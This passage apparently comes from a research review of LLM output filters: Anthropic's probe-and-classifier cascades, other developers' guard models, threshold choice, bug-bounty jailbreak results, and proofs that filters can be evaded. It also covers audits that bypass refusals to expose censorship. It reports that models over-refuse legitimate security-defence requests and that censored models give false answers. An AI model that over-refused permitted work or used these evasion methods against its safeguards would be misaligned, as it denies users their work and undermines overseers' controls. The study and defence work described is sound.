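before adding up the results. The sum in the denominator runs over all positions in the exchange, so the weights add up to 1. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores, and Anthropic set it to 1. This is a softmax, a standard way of turning a list of numbers into shares of a whole.

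If the smoothed logits at three positions are −4, −1 and 3, their weights are 0.1%, 1.8% and 98.1%. The table compares the resulting loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce, with the loss under equal weights.

| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.79 | 0.07 |
| Harmless | 1.13 | 3.00 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe is penalised very little for its low score on the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the final score of 3 was a false alarm, and the penalty is much larger than it would be with equal weights. This suits a streaming filter, where one false alarm is enough to cut off a good answer.

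Smoothing and softmax weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. They also did better than the first version's method of training on the highest score so far.

The softmax loss does little to reward early detection. If the probe gives low scores to several harmful sentences and then a very high score to the last one, the loss is still small. The tests on the red-teaming exchanges would not have revealed this problem, because they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this way of counting may understate how many attacks succeeded.

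### The two-stage cascade

A probe takes very little compute to run. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, whose probe has about 188,000 weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, or about 377,000 operations per token in total. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many. This comparison leaves out the work of computing the activations, which the guarded model does anyway.

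Anthropic therefore uses a cascade, which runs the probe on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic. Escalation doesn't block anything by itself, so the probe's threshold can be low enough to raise many false alarms without annoying users.

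For an escalated exchange, the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Suppose the probe's logit is 3, the classifier's is −5, and the final threshold is 0. The combined score is 1.65 − 2.25 = −0.6, so the answer continues. If the classifier's logit were −1, the combined score would be 1.2 and the filter would stop the answer. The larger classifier can therefore overrule the probe, but only with a strongly negative score. It cannot catch a harmful exchange that the probe missed, because it runs only on exchanges that the probe escalates.

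An earlier cascade shows why the probe saved so much money. Its first stage was a separate language model about a third the size of the second-stage classifier, and it passed about 10% of the traffic to the second stage. If running the second stage on all traffic costs 1 unit, the first stage cost about 0.33 and the second about 0.10, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. A probe almost eliminates the first-stage cost, and passing on 5.5% of the traffic reduces the second-stage cost to about 0.055. The total falls from 0.43 to about 0.055, which agrees with the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

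The final system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the first version, which used two classifiers, added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Most of that came from reading prompts, since the conversations they sampled averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The final system uses 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's later implementation of the two-classifier design. If that implementation used about as much as the original, the final system adds a little under 1%. Anthropic also switched to newer classifier models and improved its software, so not all of this saving comes from the design.

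### Why a probe and a text classifier make a good pair

Cunningham and colleagues tested whether the two stages make different mistakes by comparing how pairs of classifiers ranked jailbreak attempts by suspiciousness. The probe and the Haiku-based classifier agreed less in their rankings than two text classifiers did. Combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, even though the text pair used more compute.

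A plausible explanation is that two text classifiers work only from the same text, so a good disguise may mislead both. The probe reads the activations of the guarded model, which has to interpret a disguised request correctly to give a useful answer. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that some jailbreaks lower a model's refusal signal but leave its harmfulness signal high.

The errors are still not fully independent. The probe was trained on labels from another Constitutional Classifier, so it may have inherited some of that classifier's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues also chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used for testing, which inflates the results. This probably matters little for the pair made up of the probe and the Haiku-based classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.

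### How other developers' filters differ

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks the topic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier determines whether the content is related to biology, and if it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Biology is probably easier to recognise than harm, and an attacker may make a dangerous request sound legitimate without hiding its subject. However, a biology student's homework also goes to the second stage, so the compute needed depends on how popular the topic is. A topic filter would save less compute on hacking, where dangerous requests resemble everyday programming questions.

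Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks on its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that read only the prompt and left probes on the model's output for future work. The main difficulty was that a Gemini prompt can contain about a million tokens. A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, because a few harmful sentences barely change the average. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, and it missed only 3%. But each of the many windows in a long prompt is another chance for a false alarm. On long harmless prompts, the false-alarm rate was 1.2% for this probe and 0.5% for the simple average.

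Their cascade also differs from Anthropic's in that it flags a prompt without a second check if the probe's score is above an upper threshold. It lets a prompt through if the score is below a lower threshold, and a larger language model decides only the cases in between. When Gemini 2.5 Flash decided the uncertain 8%, the combination made fewer weighted errors than the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Skipping the larger model on clear cases saves money, but it also means that no second classifier can correct the probe's confident false alarms.

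Developers who don't want to build their own filter can download an open guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard or WildGuard. A guard model is a separate language model that checks another model's inputs and outputs, usually for many kinds of harm, from insults to weapons. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026) reports that serving a large guard model alongside the model it guards can raise the total cost to as much as 2.7 times that of the guarded model alone.

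The same tests compared two versions of Qwen3Guard on harmful responses. The version that scores responses as they stream was somewhat less accurate, with an average F1 of 0.830, compared with 0.866 for the version that reads complete responses. Both versions scored below 0.1 on prompts from the biology part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons. Many of those questions look like ordinary science, and it is debatable whether a filter should block them. Still, a developer mainly concerned about biological weapons probably needs a classifier trained on its own, more specific rules.

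PGuard reads the guarded model's activations, as Anthropic's probe does, and learns how much weight to give each layer at each token. It slowed the output of a 122-billion-parameter model by 0.8% to 2.3%. Some variants also keep a running memory of the answer, which raised the average F1 on responses from 0.795 to as much as 0.860 on a smaller model. This supports Anthropic's decision to smooth scores over several tokens. Alibaba instead handled the harmless-opening problem by labelling separate segments of each training example, which shows the classifier more precisely where the harm is but requires more labelling.

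Alibaba also tested PGuard as the first stage of a cascade, followed by a guard model that reasons before it gives a verdict. On a set of ordinary traffic, PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses, and the second stage cleared most of them, leaving 0.056% blocked. Here too, the second stage checks only what the first one flags, so all of the improvement came from removing false alarms.

### How much text to read before judging

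Researchers disagree about how often a streaming filter should decide whether to block. *FreoStream* (2026) points out that a filter that judges each token cannot see what comes next, so it tends to block sensitive but harmless text and miss some jailbreaks. To avoid judging fragments, *SentGuard* (2026) collects whole sentences in a small buffer and releases them only after checking them. This presumably adds a short delay, which matters less in a chat than in a voice call.

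A filter can also keep scoring every token but use more evidence for each score. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines signals from several layers and accumulates them over successive tokens. It starts with one label for each complete response and gradually estimates where the harm began. According to *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), StreamGuard instead predicts how harmful the likely continuations of a text would be. That paper's own method returns to fixed text patterns and makes exactly the same decisions as a filter that buffers the text before checking it. This works only for rules that a developer can write as patterns, so the method can't recognise a paraphrase.

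Harmful content often appears early enough in a response for any of these methods to be useful. Of the unsafe responses PGuard detected, it caught 86.3% within the first tenth of their length. But those responses came from standard safety tests, and an attacker who knows about the filter can try to make the harmful content appear gradually.

### Do probes get better as models grow?

Each new model needs a new probe because activations mean different things in different models. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tested whether a developer could predict a probe's quality before training it. They trained Anthropic's type of probe and a simpler one on 20 open models from five families, using between 32 and a million labelled examples. For each probe, they measured the chance that it would rank a random pair of examples, one from each class, in the wrong order.

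On the task of telling true statements from false ones, this error fell from 0.18 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 for one with 72 billion. Each doubling in size reduced it by about 14%. The error also fell steadily on five other tasks, including recognising harmful requests inside jailbreaks, though at different rates. Larger models also needed fewer labelled examples to get halfway from chance to their best performance, with the smallest needing about 8,200 and the largest about 240.

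The simpler probe reads one layer at the last token only. It was the better choice when there were few labels, but Anthropic's design overtook it at about 9,100 labels on a model with 32 billion parameters. Wu and Wei used only smaller models to predict that this would happen at 9,300 labels.

These results are encouraging for developers of large models, but they don't translate directly into better filters. The error measure averages over all thresholds, while a deployed filter must use one that blocks very few harmless conversations. Two probes with the same average error can perform quite differently at that threshold.

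### Setting the threshold

Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off, because a lower one blocks more harmful answers but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests or answers that the filter blocks. Anthropic first decides how many false positives it will tolerate, then catches as much harm as possible within that limit.

Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks. They rejected any combination that blocked more than an extra 0.5% of the longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. The limit was 5% for single-question WildChat conversations and an extra 5% for OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that look harmful.

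Cunningham and colleagues mostly used a simpler rule, setting the threshold so that a classifier flagged 0.1% of WildChat conversations. For 10,000 conversations, the threshold would be just below the tenth-highest score. This rule makes comparisons fair because a classifier can't appear more robust just by blocking more of everything. For the first stage of their earlier cascade, they instead chose a threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks and relied on the second stage to limit false positives.

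Kramár and colleagues weighted each kind of error and chose the threshold with the lowest weighted total. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. Blocking one percentage point more of ordinary requests is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces missed attacks by more than ten points. For the security questions, a reduction of more than 0.4 points is enough. Google's weights reflect how rare attacks are among all requests, but they also mean that the filter will wrongly block people who work in security more often than everyone else.

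PGuard has separate thresholds for each category of harm and for prompts and responses, so a developer could block an answer about nerve agents at a much lower score than an insult. The developer also chooses whether a high score interrupts the answer, steers it or only produces a report.

A threshold chosen on one collection of conversations may behave differently on another. The first three systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared were all set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but they refused only 0.036% to 0.073% of live traffic. A filter for a chemistry company could just as easily refuse more than intended, so developers need to check the threshold against their own traffic.

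## How well do output filters hold, and what do they cost?

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own Constitutional Classifiers. The company has an interest in good results, but it has published some of the failures and enough numbers for others to check its comparisons.

### The first system under attack

Sharma and colleagues began with a prototype that put robustness ahead of almost everything else. They invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that would get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,700 hours. A language model graded the answers they obtained against a checklist of details taken from an unguarded model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. None of the 113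 reports passed on all ten questions, and only nine passed on more than six.

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result shows little about a filter that anyone would deploy. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version, trained only on chemical weapons, and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts. The prompts combined techniques from published attacks and internal red-teaming, and all of them worked on a model without safety training. Sharma and colleagues reported that 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it was protected only by its own refusals, and 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers guarded it. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which is about 19 conversations and too few for statistical significance.

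A fixed set of prompts can't show how well a filter holds against attackers who adapt to it, so in February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and challenged the public to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with it and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic called another participant's jailbreak borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of one answer and adapt the attack to some of the questions. Anthropic announced its $20,000 prize for a universal jailbreak only on the third day, so weaker incentives may partly explain why nobody succeeded earlier.

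The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to test a dubious nerve agent recipe to find out whether it worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate people who kept triggering them and patch the weakness. But a determined group could work for months rather than a week. The 3,700 hours were spent finding the jailbreak, and anyone who learns of it afterwards can use it in much less time.

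Sharma and colleagues also replayed some of the prototype's red-teaming prompts against different combinations of defences. A model without safety training gave a passing answer to about 16% of them. They attribute this low figure to participants changing the meaning of the questions to get past the filter. Refusal training reduced the figure to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore accounted for most of the reduction. But participants had designed these prompts to get past refusal, which makes refusal look weaker than it is against plain harmful requests.

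An imperfect filter may still prevent a good deal of harm if an attacker needs many answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of several steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers throughout a ten-step project is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. But the steps are not independent if the attacker has a universal jailbreak, because a technique that works on one step will probably work on the next.

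### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues tested Anthropic's later designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get passing answers to more than five of eight target questions. The pass mark is again half the unguarded model's score. Their baseline was their own version of the old design, with separate input and output classifiers. The table shows computation relative to that baseline, and its 95% intervals are calculated from the counts, assuming that vulnerabilities turn up randomly and independently.

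| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries (95% interval) | Computing cost | Refusals of live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 queries | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 queries | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
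| Final system, with a probe | 1 in 198,000 queries | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability, so the difference from the first system could be due to chance. Under a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, a count of one is compatible with a true average between about 0.03 and 5.6. Over 198,000 queries, that is 0.1 to 28 per million, a range that includes the first system's 18.7. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time.

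The evidence is somewhat better for the move to exchange classifiers, which judge the answer together with the conversation. The three later systems all use them, and together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate. If the true rate had never changed, chance would produce a gap at least this large in their favour about 4.5% of the time. That probability would be higher if the vulnerabilities weren't independent, and they may not have been, since a participant who finds one weakness can base several attacks on it.

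The tests also differed in their models, questions and rewards. The first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues don't think the change of model between the first two tests affected the results much, because the classifiers largely determine how robust a system is. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old four, with their checklists, as examples. It also raised the maximum reward to $35,000 but paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions.

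The examples should have helped attackers, but the new rewards gave them less reason to submit an attack that answered six or seven questions. Participants also no longer had to spend credits on queries. If they therefore sent more queries per idea, the rate per query would have fallen even without a better filter.

The times participants reported don't show steady progress either. The four attacks that got passing answers to all eight questions from the first system took an average of 27 hours each. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the one in the final system took 30.

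No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of red-teaming. No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak that made the cascade answer in as much detail as an unguarded model, either. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Their results are probably a better guide than the programme's to what a well-funded attacker could do.

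Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system does. The reduction in computation is much better established, because measuring it doesn't depend on a few rare events.

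### Does evading a filter spoil the answer?

Getting past a filter is of little use if the disguise ruins the answer. The drop in Claude Opus 4's GPQA Diamond score under disguise is larger than it looks, because guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The model normally scores 49 points above guessing, but its margin fell to 24 points under one of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tried and to 7 under the other.

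*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using five sets of biology questions, and found that more capable models lost less of their ability when jailbroken. Opus 4.6, at its highest reasoning setting, lost very little under nearly all of the attacks. Perhaps a stronger model can disguise its output and still have enough capacity left to answer the questions well.

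Most of those 28 jailbreaks don't get past current production classifiers, and the biology questions were harmless, so the results don't show that the same attacks would work on a live system. But Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 bypass, got past deployed safeguards without meaningfully reducing the model's ability. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* therefore advises developers not to assume that a jailbroken model is less useful unless they have tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task. This seems right, so the GPQA figures shouldn't reassure anyone about newer models.

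### Filters from other developers

Most published attacks target a model without the filters a real product would add. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested ten published attacks on seven models, though not in every combination, and added six filters. Most of the filters checked both the prompt and the answer. The test set had 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless one on the same subject.

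Nearly every kind of attack was detected by at least one filter, so Xin and colleagues conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how well jailbreaks work in practice. This is true of attackers who ignore the filter, but detection by at least one filter is a generous standard, because a developer has to choose filters in advance. Some of the best detectors were also the most disruptive. The next table shows how the filters did on requests without a jailbreak.

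| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.67 |
| OpenAI's o3, used as a judge | 99% | 14% | 7.22 |

PromptGuard caught every harmful request because it flagged every request, including the harmless ones. The reasoning model o3 let through very few jailbreaks, but it cost about one cent per check, or $96,000 for 10 million exchanges. The harmless requests in the test were deliberately similar to harmful ones, so these filters would flag a much smaller share of ordinary traffic. The requests flagged by mistake included one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed over the last few decades and one for a poem about the Holocaust.

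Xin and colleagues also adapted one automated attack to take account of the filter's verdict. With OpenAI's moderation service, the original attack succeeded 28.4% of the time and the adapted one 88.3%. Without a filter, the success rate was 97.6%. The adapted attack needed an average of 3.4 rounds instead of 2.0, so they argue that the filter makes jailbreaking take meaningfully more effort. But 1.4 extra automated rounds don't seem like much of an obstacle. The filter in this test was a general moderation tool that missed 23% of plain harmful requests, so a specialised system may well do better.

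McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that layered open filters stopped ordinary attacks on a set of severely harmful requests but mostly failed against an attack designed for layered defences.

### How many blocks are mistakes?

A refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible for most users. But when harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter blocks are harmless.

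Suppose a filter checks 10 million exchanges and blocks 0.05% of them, or 5,000. If 100 of the exchanges are harmful and the filter catches 95 of those, the other 4,905 blocks are mistakes. Only 1.9% of the blocks are correct, even though the filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly blocks only about one harmless exchange in 2,000. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only 95 exchanges, about a fiftieth as many.

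The result depends on how common misuse is, which nobody knows precisely. If 1,000 exchanges were harmful and the accuracy stayed the same, 950 of the 5,000 blocks would be correct, or 19%. Either way, a single block is weak evidence against a user, and a developer who closed accounts because of one would mostly punish innocent people.

Repeated blocks are stronger evidence than a single block, but less so for people whose work involves sensitive subjects. A toxicologist may trigger the filter every week, while most users never do. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their text classifiers did. An average over all traffic doesn't show this effect, because most traffic has nothing to do with science.

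Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 shows how often classifiers can intervene unnecessarily. When the classifiers flag a biology question, the system falls back to a weaker model. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the classifiers, which reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, according to IT之家's *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026).

Anthropic says that the classifiers now distinguish harmless from risky questions more accurately. However, a more lenient filter would also produce fewer fallbacks, so we can't tell from the 85% figure alone how much of the improvement came from accuracy. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company still blocks work with both beneficial and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. Much of the burden therefore still falls on the people in those fields with the most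 legitimate need for the model.

Models also refuse legitimate requests in computer security. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, March 2026) examined 2,390 requests from a national student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a sanctioned defender, yet the three models tested, all from 2024, refused 291 of them (12.2%), counting answers too vague to be useful. Refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These refusals came from the models themselves, not from a filter.

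The models were least helpful with some of the most urgent work. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others.

Models refused 21.8% of requests from defenders who said they had permission and 11.6% of requests from defenders who didn't say so. Differences in the kinds of task could explain part of that gap, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of permission from the requests that had them. The refusal rate for those requests fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks, which often include them.

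An output filter could make the same kind of mistake, because attackers and defenders often need the same answer. Reading the whole conversation helps only if it contains reliable evidence of who is asking. Anyone can claim to have permission, which is a good reason to verify users separately. The 12.2% isn't comparable to Anthropic's 0.05%, because the first figure covers security specialists under attack and the second covers all traffic through a filter for a few kinds of weapon.

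### Limits in principle

Better training data and larger classifiers can reduce a filter's errors, but several mathematical results suggest that no filter can eliminate them. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives two proofs and a more practical argument.

Their first proof uses Rice's theorem. Let $L(M)$ be the set of inputs that a program $M$ accepts, which stands for its behaviour, and let $\mathbb{P}$ be the set of permitted behaviours. If some programs behave in a permitted way and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program $M$ whether $L(M)$ belongs to $\mathbb{P}$. A filter that has to decide whether any given piece of code is malicious faces this kind of undecidable problem.

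The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, so, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real machines. It also rules out only methods that judge every program correctly. Antivirus software has the same limit and is still useful. A filter can judge most programs correctly and block the ones it can't judge, though this causes more false positives.

The second proof concerns filters that check only the output. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden if the user can decode it. If a filter permits some texts and forbids others, there is always a code that turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. Any permitted text might then be a coded version of a forbidden one, and the filter can't rule this out without information about which codes the user can decode.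 The only consistent policies are therefore to permit everything or forbid everything.

This proof only concerns filters that never let a disguised text through, so it doesn't rule out one that stops 95% of attacks. It also assumes that the model follows the user's code perfectly. Claude Opus 4 couldn't always disguise its GPQA answers without losing accuracy, but the assumption becomes more realistic as models improve.

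Glukhov and colleagues concede that the proof doesn't cover filters that also read the input. An exchange classifier can read the instructions for the code, but it may be unable to work out what complicated instructions will do, so the first proof remains relevant.

The more practical argument is that harmless parts can be combined into something harmful. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is made of functions that can each have ordinary uses, and someone can request them in separate conversations. A filter that judges one conversation at a time can't stop this, however accurate it is.

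The user must know which parts to ask for and how to combine them. An expert may already know this when a novice does not, so the argument is most worrying when applied to people who need the least help. In the most extreme version, a filter that allowed only two answers would still leak one bit of information per conversation. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations, which a developer could easily notice by monitoring accounts. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating filtering as a security problem and using established methods such as monitoring and access controls, which limit what untrusted users and inputs can reach.

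Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove stronger results in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their main theorem is that for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that a filter cannot tell from the innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model. The theorem assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which someone can create quickly but which take everyone else a set amount of computing time to solve.

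The standard puzzle asks for the remainder when $r^{2^t}$ is divided by $n$, where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. Without the primes, the only known way to solve it is to start with $r$ and square $t$ times in a row, and extra computers don't help. Someone who knows the primes $p$ and $q$ can first replace the exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$. For example, let $p=5$, $q=11$, $r=2$ and $t=10$. The exponent is 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 24 after division by 40, and $2^{24}$ leaves 16 after division by 55. Squaring ten times, starting with 2, leaves the same remainder, but this method would be slow if $t$ were in the billions, while the shortcut would still be fast.

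In the proof, solving such a puzzle reveals a harmful instruction hidden in an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, while the faster filter can't detect that the prompt hides an instruction. Two further theorems cover slower filters. They rely on more widely accepted cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that anyone can use.

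A fourth theorem covers output filters, including ones that run for longer than the model. For any language model, there is another model, about equally fast, with harmful outputs that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. This theorem also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. It defines harm by an "oracle", a stand-in for real-world consequences that neither the model nor the filter can consult. The proof builds an oracle that counts an output as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful solution. This definition fits weapons instructions poorly, because they help a novice only if the novice can read them. It fits better with a business plan or a scientific proposal whose bad effects nobody can foresee.

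All four theorems prove that such models can exist, not that any company has built one. Ball and colleagues admit that their models are contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, thieves used a seemingly artificial flaw to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Still, a model that solves hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds would probably have to come from a malicious developer or sabotaged training. The theorems are therefore more worrying for someone who adds a filter to a model from an untrusted source than for a company that filters its own model.

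Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't guarantee safety. Their proofs don't apply to a probe that reads the model's activations, because a model that has unlocked a hidden instruction must represent it somewhere while carrying it out. Only testing can show whether a probe would recognise that representation.

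## Why do auditors use the same methods as attackers?

In an audit, the developer or outsiders examine a model's knowledge, its tendencies and anything it hides. Refusals get in the way because a model with knowledge of how to make a toxin and one without it may refuse in the same words. A refusal can also hide political censorship, or an unwanted tendency that would appear only if the model continued its response. Auditors therefore often have to get past refusals, and a technique that works for them usually works for attackers too.

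### Mapping what a model won't discuss

Developers rarely publish the full list of subjects their models refuse. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that compiles such a list from the outside. It uses a known jailbreak technique to get the model to name sensitive subjects, then builds on each of those to find more. A jailbroken model may just follow the researcher's lead, so the program checks every subject separately without the jailbreak. It has the model write six requests about the subject and counts the subject as forbidden if the model refuses at least half the time.

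They first tried the program on Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose public safety-training data let them list 36 forbidden subjects to check the results against. They report in their abstract that the program found 31, although their breakdown by category adds up to 30. Asking the model directly for its forbidden subjects found 28 with fewer prompts, so the jailbreak added little there. It was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, where direct questions failed to reveal the subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Rager and colleagues also tested Llama-3.3-70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 and a version of DeepSeek's model that the company Perplexity had altered to remove censorship.

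DeepSeek-R1-70B normally reasons in writing before it answers. In 96% of its refusals, this reasoning was empty. But only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. The rest included short harmless answers and longer ones that followed the Chinese Communist Party's official positions. When Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three. Empty reasoning is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't seem to cause the refusals.

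Perplexity had tested its altered model for political censorship and found none, but it used a fixed set of questions, which can only find problems its designers thought to ask about. The program found refusals that matched the party's positions, though according to the abstract they came from a compressed version of the model, with less precise weights.

### Getting at knowledge behind false answers

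A censored model may refuse to answer, which is easy to notice, but it may also give a confident false answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of getting the truth out of such models. Earlier researchers had mostly trained models to keep a secret and then tried to extract it, but an implanted secret may be unusually easy to find. Chinese open-weight models offer a more natural test. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods about Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests but sometimes answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the knowledge.

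Casademunt and colleagues generated 960 questions on 12 censored subjects and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They tuned their techniques on 10 of these and tested them on the other 90. To score the answers, they collected more than 1,500 facts from an uncensored model and checked them with another.

Some of the techniques changed the prompt, and others changed the model's activations or weights. The most reliable were an unusual prompt format, examples of truthful answers, and fine-tuning the model to be honest about unrelated subjects. The strongest techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. None eliminated all the false answers, and one increased them in one of the two Qwen3 models.

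This ranking depends on the choice of questions. Casademunt and colleagues chose to favour questions that drew a mix of true and false answers over ones the model always refused. For questions the model always refused, they expected removing the refusal direction from the weights to work best by far. An auditor whose main obstacle is refusal might therefore need a different method from the one that did best in this study.

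Some audits don't require a bypass. When Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored models to judge whether their own answers were true, the models did nearly as well as an uncensored one. Probes trained on unrelated statements were about as accurate and took less compute. An auditor can use these methods to identify which answers to distrust, but not to recover the information the model left out.

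An auditor can also compare a model's reasoning with its final answer, if the developer shows both. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara did this with DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 (*Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, 2025). They took 646 subjects from an archive of articles censored in China and asked the model to comment on each. Twelve requests produced an error message or a blank reply. In another 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning contained key words from the subject but the answer contained none. This never happened with 20 comparison subjects unrelated to China.

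Counting key words is a crude test of censorship. It flags an answer that discusses a protest without using the key words, but not one that names the protest and leaves out the deaths. Qiu and colleagues also used DeepSeek's hosted service, so a separate filter may have caused some of the blocked replies, especially those with the error message "Content Exists Risk". An outsider can't easily tell the effects of such a filter from those of the model's own training.

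### What a recovered answer proves

Recovering a hidden answer shows an auditor that the model has the information, but not whether the model would reveal or use it in practice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, separated the two by giving models two-option questions and instructing them to withhold the correct option. In their main model, Qwen2.5-7B, a simple probe could always read the correct option from the activations, although the model never gave it.

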